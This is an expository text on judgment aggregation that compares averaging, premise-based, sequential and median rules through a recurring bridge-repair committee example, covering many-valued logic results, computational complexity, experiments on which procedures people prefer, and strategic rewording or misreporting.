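If the ratings are degrees of truth, the rating of "p and q" is usually the lower of the ratings of p and q. Suppose one member rates p at 1 and q at 0, and another rates p at 0 and q at 1. Both must rate "p and q" at 0, so its average is 0. But p and q each average 1/2, which implies a rating of 1/2 for "p and q". The averages are therefore inconsistent even before anyone applies a threshold.

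Uhl (2023), in *Fuzzy-logic-based Judgment Aggregation*, proves that averaging breaks the links between issues whenever two members disagree about which of two statements, p and q, is truer and the list of issues includes "p and q" or "p or q". Each member rates "p and q" at the lower of their ratings for p and q. If one member rates q below p, the average for "p and q" falls below the average for p. If another rates p below q, it also falls below the average for q, so it cannot equal the lower of the two averages, as the link requires.

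Averaging works if all members put the basic statements in the same order. Suppose two members rate A at 0.9 and 0.5, and B at 0.6 and 0.2. Each rates C the same as B, so C and B both average 0.4, as they should. Uhl reports this result for lists in which "not" applies only to whole statements, and extends it to other rules that use one formula for every issue. For the extension, the formula must also be monotonic, since a rule that lowered the group's rating as members raised theirs would reverse the order. In the bridge committee, the members who accept only A and those who accept only B have opposite orders, so the committee's averages are inconsistent as degrees of truth, although they are coherent as probabilities.

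Changing the formula does not help much. Uhl states that when two members order p and q in opposite ways, no rule can treat all members alike and all issues alike and remain consistent. This is slightly too strong, because a rule that gives every statement 1/2, whatever the members think, meets all the conditions. Requiring the group to respect unanimity excludes that rule and restores the impossibility. Suppose some members rate p at 1 and q at 0, and the rest do the reverse. Everyone rates "p and q" at 0, so the group must as well, which requires rating p or q at 0. Since every member rates q the same as "not p", the other statement gets 1. When the members use only 0 and 1, the group therefore does too, and the dictatorship theorem applies.

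Pauly and van Hees had already found in 2006 that extra truth values do not prevent dictatorship. As Uhl presents their theorem, it allows any fixed, finite number of truth values and requires the list of statements to include at least two basic statements and the conjunctions of the basic statements and denials on it. Any rule that decides issue by issue, always gives consistent values and is sufficiently responsive to the members' judgments is then a dictatorship. "And" again takes the lower value, but an unusual "not" moves each value up by one step and the highest value down to the lowest, so with three values the denial of a completely false statement is half true. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary fuzzy logic than about many-valued logics in general.

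### A looser meaning of "and"

Whether a group can escape depends on how true a conclusion must be, given how true its premises are. Duddy and Piggins (2013), in *Many-valued judgment aggregation*, look for the exact boundary. They set a lower limit on the conclusion's truth with a formula called a triangular norm. Three common triangular norms give different limits for the bridge committee, whose averages for A and B are both 5/7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

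| Formula for premises rated x and y | Lowest permitted rating of C | Is the committee's average of 3/7 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum: the lower of x and y | 5/7 | no |
| Product: x × y | 25/49 | no |
| Łukasiewicz: x + y - 1, or 0 if that is negative | 3/7 | yes, exactly |

Under the Łukasiewicz formula, two partly true premises can have a completely false conclusion, since two premises at 1/2 give a limit of 0. The other two formulas don't allow this. In a working-paper version of *Many-valued judgment aggregation*, Duddy and Piggins (2009) prove that a group using a rule that works issue by issue and respects unanimity can avoid giving any member a veto if and only if the formula allows such conclusions. A member has a veto if the group rates a statement 0 whenever that member does. Their version of a totally blocked list leaves out denials, so the three bridge statements qualify,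 although they do not in the yes-or-no theorem.

To prove that escape is possible, Duddy and Piggins use a median rather than the average. Their rule takes the middle value of the members' lowest rating, their highest rating and a fixed number, which can be 1/2 under the Łukasiewicz formula. The bridge committee has ratings of both 0 and 1 on each of its three statements, so it would rate all three at 1/2. No single member can force a rating of 0, but a single dissenter can bring the group down from 1 to 1/2, which is close to the deadlock of a unanimity rule.

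Under the Łukasiewicz formula, the plain average does better. C must be no truer than either A or B and at least as true as x + y - 1, the same limits that coherent probabilities obey. Averages preserve limits of this form. But averaging works here only because the formula sets a minimum for C. If C had to equal x + y - 1 exactly (or 0 when that is negative), averaging would fail again. For example, if one member rates all three statements 1 and another rates them all 0, each statement averages 1/2, but C would have to be 0.

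Members of the bridge committee mostly disagree about facts they are unsure of, so it is better to interpret their ratings as probabilities. Degrees of truth suit statements with no sharp boundary, such as "the bridge is busy". A committee that uses degrees of truth should decide what "and" means before it averages, because the same ratings can be consistent under one formula for "and" and inconsistent under another.

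### Strengths of preference

When ratings express how much members want something, a link between issues may limit what the group can do without limiting what members can reasonably want. Suppose a city can afford a new library or a new swimming pool, but not both, and every member rates each project at +0.8. It is reasonable to want both. But the averages are also +0.8, so with any threshold up to that level the group is in favour of both projects, which it cannot pay for. The safe-threshold formula does not prevent this, because it assumes that each member's own ratings obey the link. The group needs the members to say which project they would give up.

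Other links do restrict preferences. If a member prefers x to y by some amount and y to z by another, it is natural to expect the member to prefer x to z by the sum. This holds when each preference is a difference between scores for the options. Averages preserve such sums, so average strengths of preference never form a cycle. For example, if each of the 20 people whose pairwise majorities formed a cycle gives 1 to their first choice, 1/2 to their second and 0 to their last, the average scores are 0.6 for z, 0.475 for x and 0.425 for y, so the group prefers z to x and x to y. The pairwise votes produced a cycle because they recorded the direction of each preference but not its size. Adding a threshold h to the averages does not create a cycle either, because if x leads y by at least h and y leads z by at least h, then x leads z by at least 2h.

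Dietrich and List consider a different reading of such comparisons, in which each member gives a probability that x is really better than y. On this reading, the shares from the same 20 people become probabilities of 0.7 for x over y, 0.55 for y over z and 0.75 for z over x. These probabilities are coherent, but accepting every comparison with a probability above 1/2 produces the cycle again.

A wish may also depend on a belief. Suppose one member thinks there is an 80% chance that the bridge is unsafe and values repairing an unsafe bridge at 10 million euros, while another puts the chance at 20% and the value at 2 million. If repairing a safe bridge is worth nothing, they value the repair at 8 million and 0.4 million, an average of 4.2 million. But multiplying their average probability of 50% by their average valuation of 6 million gives 3 million. Averaging beliefs and values separately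 gives a different result from averaging the conclusions, because the average of products is generally not the product of the averages. The results would be the same if all members placed the same value on repairing an unsafe bridge and differed only about the probability that it is unsafe.

### A common scale across members

Even where averages preserve the link, they are meaningful only if members use the scale in the same way. Two forecasters who give an event a probability of 0.8 are making the same claim, and others can check whether the events each one rates at 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. No similar test shows whether one member's rating of +0.8 reflects as strong a wish as another's.

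Suppose one member rates the library +0.8 and the pool +0.2, and a second rates the library -0.2 and the pool +0.2. The average ratings are +0.3 for the library and +0.2 for the pool.

| How the second member uses the scale | Corrected ratings, second member | Corrected averages |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first member | -0.2, +0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Uses numbers half as large for the same feelings | -0.4, +0.4 | 0.2, 0.3 |
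| Rates everything 0.3 too high | -0.5, -0.1 | 0.15, 0.05 |

A difference in the size of members' units can change which project comes first. A difference in their zero points shifts both averages equally, so it can change the stances but not the ranking. With h at 0.2, the group is positive on both projects in the first row and neutral on both in the last. A council that only wants to rank projects therefore needs its members to share a unit, and one that applies thresholds also needs them to share a zero point.

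Labelling the points on the scale can help, especially if the labels describe what a member would be willing to give up. A group can also correct the ratings afterwards, as the friendliness term in the Community Notes formula does for raters who are generous to every note. Stretching each member's ratings to fill the range from -1 to +1 would remove some differences in units, but it assumes that everyone cares equally about the issue that matters most to them. It would also make a member's corrected rating of one issue depend on their ratings of the others, so the group would no longer be deciding issue by issue.

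## Rules that settle all the issues together

A group can always give complete and consistent answers if it doesn't decide each issue from that issue's ratings alone. When majorities conflict, the group must overrule at least one of them. In the bridge committee, five of the seven members accept A (the bridge is unsafe), five accept B (the money is available) and only three accept C (the city should repair the bridge this year). Rules that settle all the issues together differ in which majorities they overrule.

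### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

The premise-based rule decides A and B by majority, derives the stance on C from those results and ignores the ratings of C. The committee accepts A and B, so it also accepts C, that the city should repair the bridge. The conclusion-based rule uses only the ratings of C, so the committee rejects C and takes no stance on A or B. An official would then learn that the city should not repair the bridge, but not whether the bridge is safe.

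Both rules need someone to decide which issues are the premises. Grossi and Pigozzi (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation: A Primer*, say that how to do this in a principled way is an open question. If the premises are themselves linked, the majority judgments on them can also be inconsistent.

Grossi and Pigozzi also report that Bovens and Rabinowicz, and separately List, found the premise-based rule better at reaching the truth, provided that members judge independently and are right more often than wrong. In small groups, however, this depends on what the truth is. Suppose each of seven members is right about A and about B with probability 0.6, independently. The chance that the group is right about C is then:

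| Which premises are true | Premise-based rule | Conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 22% |
| Only one | 79% | 94% |
| Neither | 92% | 98% |

If the four combinations of facts are equally likely, the conclusion-based rule is right slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 75% for the premise-based rule. In a very large group, the premise-based rule is almost always right, while the conclusion-based rule almost always rejects a repair that the city should make, because most members wrongly reject C when both premises are true.

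The premise-based rule can overrule even a unanimous group. Grossi and Pigozzi describe an example by the economist Klaus Nehring, in which a defendant owes damages only if there was a duty of care, the defendant was negligent and the negligence caused the harm. Each of three judges rejects a different condition, so all three oppose damages. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so the court awards damages. Nehring defends this result, arguing that if the conditions are independent questions, the judges' verdicts add no relevant information to their votes on the conditions. On this view, unanimity matters more when members share a self-interest in the outcome than when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do.

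Requiring the group to respect unanimous conclusions as well can leave only rules under which one member dictates the premises. Dietrich and Mongin showed in 2010 that this happens for some links between premises and conclusions.

### Voting in a fixed order

A sequential priority rule takes the issues one at a time. The group votes on each issue unless its earlier stances already imply an answer, in which case it adopts that answer. The bridge committee has six possible orders, and the result depends only on which issue comes last:

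| Last issue | A | B | C | Majority overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | positive | positive | positive | 4 to 3 against C |
| B | positive | negative | negative | 5 to 2 for B |
| A | negative | positive | negative | 5 to 2 for A |

If the committee takes the issues in the order A, B, C, it decides to repair the bridge, as under the premise-based rule. If it takes them in the order C, A, B, it rejects the repair, accepts that the bridge is unsafe and must therefore conclude that there is no money, although five members think there is.

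An example by Dietrich and List, retold by Grossi and Pigozzi, shows how serious the choice of order can be. Three presidents judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is right if and only if it has the weapons. Two of the three deny that it has them, two favour action and two accept the link. If they vote on the weapons first and the link second, they decide against action. If they vote on the action first and the link second, they decide to act and then infer that the weapons exist. The second order lets the group's choice of policy determine its judgment of fact, so a group that uses a sequential rule has good reason to vote on questions of fact before questions of action.

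### The median rule

The median rule needs neither an order nor a list of premises. It takes the average rating on every issue and compares all the permitted combinations of answers. Each combination gets a score, which is the sum over the issues of

(average rating) × (stance),

where the stance is +1 or -1. The combination with the highest score wins.

| Combination | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
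| All three | 3/7 + 3/7 - 1/7 | 5/7 |
| Only A | 3/7 - 3/7 + 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Only B | -3/7 + 3/7 + 1/7 | 1/7 |
| None | -3/7 - 3/7 + 1/7 | -5/7 |

The committee accepts all three statements, which overrules only the narrow majority against C. The forbidden combination of A, B and "not C" would have scored 1. Whenever the majority answers are consistent, they have the highest score, so the median rule adopts them.

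Counting disagreements gives the same result. Accepting all three statements conflicts with two members on A, two on B and four on C, for a total of eight disagreements. Accepting only A or only B produces ten, and rejecting all three produces 13. This is why the rule is also called "distance-based". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers took this version from belief merging, the branch of computer science that combines conflicting databases or sensor readings.

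One weakness is that outcomes can tie. If the three rows of the committee's table had the same number of members, the averages would be 1/3, 1/3 and -1/3. "All three", "only A" and "only B" would each score 1/3, so the group would need another way to choose among them.

The median rule can reject a premise that a majority accepts. Suppose one member accepts all three statements, three accept only A and three accept only B. A and B each pass by four votes to three, so under the premise-based rule the committee repairs the bridge, although six of the seven members oppose the repair. Under the median rule, "all three" scores -3/7, while "only A" and "only B" tie at 5/7. The committee therefore does not repair the bridge, but the tie does not settle which condition fails.

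For rankings, the median rule is the voting method John Kemeny proposed in 1959. For the 20 people whose pairwise majorities formed a cycle, it reverses the smallest lead, y's over z, and ranks z first, x second and y third.

The median rule, unlike a safe threshold, works even when the members' own ratings violate the links. If everyone wants both the library and the swimming pool but the city cannot afford both, the rule selects the project with the higher average rating.

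### The case for the median rule

*The median rule in judgement aggregation* (Nehring and Pivato, 2018) derives the median rule from three conditions. It starts by comparing two permitted combinations. For every possible size of lead, it counts the issues on which each combination agrees with a majority that has at least that lead. If one combination never has the lower count and sometimes has the higher, the group should not choose the other.

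This comparison is enough to settle the bridge committee's case. "All three" matches two majorities that lead by 3/7. "Only A" matches one that leads by 3/7 and one that leads by 1/7, so it loses, and so do "only B" and "none". Nehring and Pivato's full condition applies the same test when a group treats several separate problems of the same kind as one large problem.

The other two conditions are continuity and reinforcement. Continuity means that tiny changes in the distribution of opinions do not abruptly remove a winning combination. Reinforcement means that if two groups separately choose the same combination, the merged group also chooses it. Nehring and Pivato prove that only the median rule meets all three conditions, as long as the answers members may hold are varied enough. The four combinations in the bridge example are.

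Reinforcement is the easiest condition to doubt. It suits groups that want a compromise, since a combination that minimises disagreement in each of two groups also minimises it in both together. Nehring and Pivato find it less compelling for questions of fact. If one group is unanimous on an issue and the other is almost evenly split, the merged group may have a clear majority but no unanimity, and this different body of evidence might favour a different conclusion. Without reinforcement, rules that give large majorities more than proportional weight are also possible. Nehring and Pivato offer a replacement condition that again yields the median rule: a given change of opinion in one part of the group must always count in the same way, whatever the rest think.

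They also consider it "quite arbitrary" to give premises and conclusions equal weight. If C counts w times as much as A or B, "all three" scores (6 - w)/7 in the bridge committee, while "only A" and "only B" each score w/7. The committee repairs the bridge if w is below 3 but not if w is above 3. Premise-based and conclusion-based voting are the two extremes of this scale.

A practical advantage of settling all the issues together is that the same formula works for any list of issues. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) leaves out quota rules because the quota needed to guarantee consistency depends on the issues. It finds that the median rule does well on a list of desirable properties.

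### Other ways to measure distance

Duddy and Piggins object that counting disagreements can count the same disagreement twice. A member who accepts all three statements and one who accepts only A disagree about B and C, but they disagree about C only because they disagree about B. Duddy and Piggins instead count the fewest logically coherent changes needed to turn one set of answers into the other, which is one here. On the bridge statements, their distance counts only disagreements about A and B, so it gives the same result as the premise-based rule. It also breaks the tie between three equal blocks in favour of accepting everything.

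Miller and Osherson distinguish four methods, which Grossi and Pigozzi summarise. All of them look for the smallest departure from the votes, but they measure it at different points. Counting each changed answer as one step, they give these results for the bridge committee:

| Method | What the group changes as little as possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (the median rule) | each member's answers, to match the group's | all three |
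| Endpoint | the majority answers, until they are consistent | tie between "all three", "only A" and "only B" |
| Full | members' answers, until the majorities are consistent | the same tie |
| Output | as in Full, but members may become inconsistent | all three |

Endpoint produces a tie because it ignores the size of majorities, so overruling four members counts the same as overruling five. Under Output, switching one opponent of C to acceptance is enough for the group to accept C. Under Full, that member must also accept the missing premise, which makes two changes, and two changes are also enough to defeat A or B. *Comparing Methods for Distance-based Many-valued Judgment Aggregation* (Thölke and Fermüller, 2026) extends the comparison to ratings with more than two levels.

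### Neutral members and neutral stances

In *Distance-Based Judgment Aggregation of Three-Valued Judgments with Weights*, Slavkovik and Jamroga (2011) let both the members and the group abstain. The group chooses the consistent set of answers closest to the members' ratings, and which set is closest depends on how far neutral is from yes and no. One distance places neutral halfway between them. Another places it as far from each as they are from each other. Suppose three members are for an issue, two are neutral and two are against. The first distance gives the median rating, neutral, while the second gives the most common rating, positive.

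The choice of distance matters even when no member is neutral. With the halfway distance, the bridge committee can use the same scores as before, with a neutral stance adding 0. Accepting A and B while staying neutral on C then scores 6/7, which beats the 5/7 for accepting all three. The result is again consistent but not deductively closed, because Slavkovik and Jamroga require only consistency. If the committee also requires closure, it accepts all three. With the third-option distance, it accepts all three even without requiring closure, because a neutral stance on C would differ from all seven members' ratings.

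Under the halfway version, the committee is neutral on C only because of the link. On an unlinked issue, it would take a side however narrow the majority. It could create a neutral zone by subtracting a fixed penalty t from the score for each issue on which it takes a side. On unlinked issues, this gives the same results as the average rule with thresholds of -t and +t, except when an average falls exactly on a threshold. On linked issues, it never produces a contradiction for any t, because the committee considers only consistent sets of answers.

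Ties can also produce neutral stances if the group takes a side only on issues where all the tied combinations agree. In the example with one member accepting everything and three on each side, the group would reject C and stay neutral on A and B. The answers shared by several complete and consistent sets are themselves consistent and closed, so this method avoids the gaps that safe thresholds leave.

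Slavkovik and Jamroga also let each member's weight vary by issue. Giving specialists more weight in this way made averaged probabilities incoherent, but it causes no such inconsistency here because the rule considers only consistent results.

In *Collective Decisions with Incomplete Individual Opinions*, Terzopoulou (2021) lets members leave issues open and weights each member according to how many issues they judge. The group then chooses the complete and consistent combination with the most weighted agreement. For example, if Ann reviews one conference paper and accepts it, while Bea and Cal each review two and reject the one Ann accepted, Ann's judgment may have a different weight from theirs.

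- If every judgment has the same weight, the group rejects the paper by two to one.
- If each reviewer divides a weight of 1 equally among their judgments, the two sides tie.
- If the reviewer with the fewest judgments has priority, the group accepts the paper.

Ann may have read her one paper more carefully, or Bea and Cal may be more experienced because they have read more. We can't tell which from the number of judgments alone. These rules allow members to be neutral, but they leave the group neutral only in a tie.

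### How hard the rules are to compute

With three issues, a committee can score every combination by hand, but thirty issues allow up to about a billion combinations. Endriss, Grandi and Porello proved in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) that the premise-based rule and quota rules remain easy to compute as the number of issues grows, but the median rule does not. Computing its result is among the hardest problems in the complexity class Θ₂ᵖ.

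Computers can solve problems in this class efficiently if they can put a small number of questions to a solver for NP problems, which include many scheduling and logic puzzles. For the median rule, each question is whether some permitted combination has at most d disagreements with the members, and each answer halves the range of possible values of d. With 1,000 members and 4,950 issues there are about five million values, so 23 questions are enough. However, no known method answers every such question in polynomial time. Slavkovik and Jamroga show that computing their three-valued rules is no harder than solving problems in this class if the number of possible scores is not too large.

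The worst case is a poor guide to how hard these rules are to compute for ordinary lists of issues. de Haan and Slavkovik (2019), in *Answer Set Programming for Judgment Aggregation*, translated several rules into a language for general-purpose logic solvers. Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, in *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, report that their programs can handle significantly larger problems than solvers of that kind. The programs use MaxSAT, a technique that looks for answers that meet every strict condition and the greatest total weight of optional ones. The median rule fits this form directly, with the links as strict conditions and the majorities as optional ones.

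The same researchers' earlier paper, *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation* (2023), tested the programs on artificial and real preference data. For the median rule, Conati and colleagues generated random rankings of five to 100 candidates by 1,000 voters. A ranking of 100 candidates involves 4,950 linked comparisons, far more than the number of issues on a typical committee's agenda. Computing time is therefore unlikely to stop a committee from using the median rule, although members may find the result harder to check than a show of hands.

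### Which procedure people prefer

Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, asked 1,092 people how seven administrators should decide whether to move an employee to a new post. The post required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Participants chose between voting on each criterion and voting on the whole profile.

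Each participant read one of four versions. The post was either coveted or unwanted, and in half of the versions the second criterion was long experience managing a team, which few young people have.

| Post | Criteria | Share who preferred voting on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | young, trilingual | 35% |
| Unwanted | young, experienced | 42% |
| Coveted | young, trilingual | 50% |
| Coveted | young, experienced | 52% |

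More people favoured voting on each criterion when the post was desirable, because that procedure gives the employee the post. Perceived simplicity accounted for about 16% of the variation in preferences, compared with 1.5% for the desirability of the post and 0.5% for the compatibility of the criteria. Most participants found a single vote on the profile simpler. However, the experiment did not vary simplicity, and people may call a procedure simple because they like it.

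Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, tested whether the same person would switch procedures. In one experiment, 260 people saw a table of seven experts' judgments of an employee. Four of the seven found the employee competent and four found the employee motivated, but only two found the employee both. The same people later saw the table with the headings "incompetent" and "unmotivated". The share who decided by a separate majority on each trait was 61% with the positive wording and 45% with the negative wording.

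In a second experiment with 244 people, the question was whether the employee was competent or motivated. The vote on the whole statement gave yes, while the separate votes on its parts gave no. For "competent or motivated", 57% of participants followed the vote on the whole statement, compared with 44% for "incompetent or unmotivated". In both experiments, participants leaned towards whichever procedure gave the result more favourable to the employee. All participants saw the positive version first, so the order may have affected their answers, though Bonnefon considers this unlikely.

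These participants judged imaginary cases and had no stake in the result. Real committee members would have more reason to choose a procedure because of the outcome it would produce, a good argument for fixing the rule before anyone sees the ratings. Voting on the reasons may also make a decision easier to accept. Bonnefon cites a 1991 experiment by Kameda in which people who disagreed with the group's verdict came to agree with it more when the discussion had covered each element separately.

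### Rewording the issues and misreporting ratings

A chair who chooses the premises can change a premise-based decision without changing anyone's mind. Grossi and Pigozzi give an example from Cariani, Pauly and Snyder that also applies to the bridge committee. The chair replaces B with the statement that A and B are either both true or both false. A member's answers to A and to this statement determine the member's answer to B, so the new list contains the same information. Five members accept A, but only three accept the new statement. The committee therefore infers that there is no money and rejects the repair.

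The median rule's result also depends on how many equivalent statements are on the list. If the committee votes on four statements that all members treat as equivalent to C, such as "the city should hire a builder this year", the majority against C counts four times. "All three" then scores 2/7, while "only A" and "only B" each score 4/7, so the repair does not go ahead. Weights can correct for such duplicates once someone notices them.

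Members can also gain by misreporting. The two who accept only A can block the repair by falsely rejecting A, under both the premise-based rule and the median rule. Under the median rule, their false ratings lower the average on A to -1/7, which makes "only B" the winner with a score of 5/7. The committee then announces that the bridge is safe, although five members believe otherwise. If only one of the two misreports, "all three" and "only B" tie.

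Working out how to manipulate the premise-based rule is NP-hard in general, which Endriss, Grandi and Porello count as good news. This offers little protection to a small committee, because anyone who can guess the other votes can try every false report in a few minutes.

Even when members rate honestly, a group may have to defend a stance that most of them reject, as the bridge committee does on the repair under the median rule. Publishing the average beside each stance would at least show this. The official would see a positive stance on C with an average of -1/7, and could tell that the decision rests on the votes about the danger and the money.
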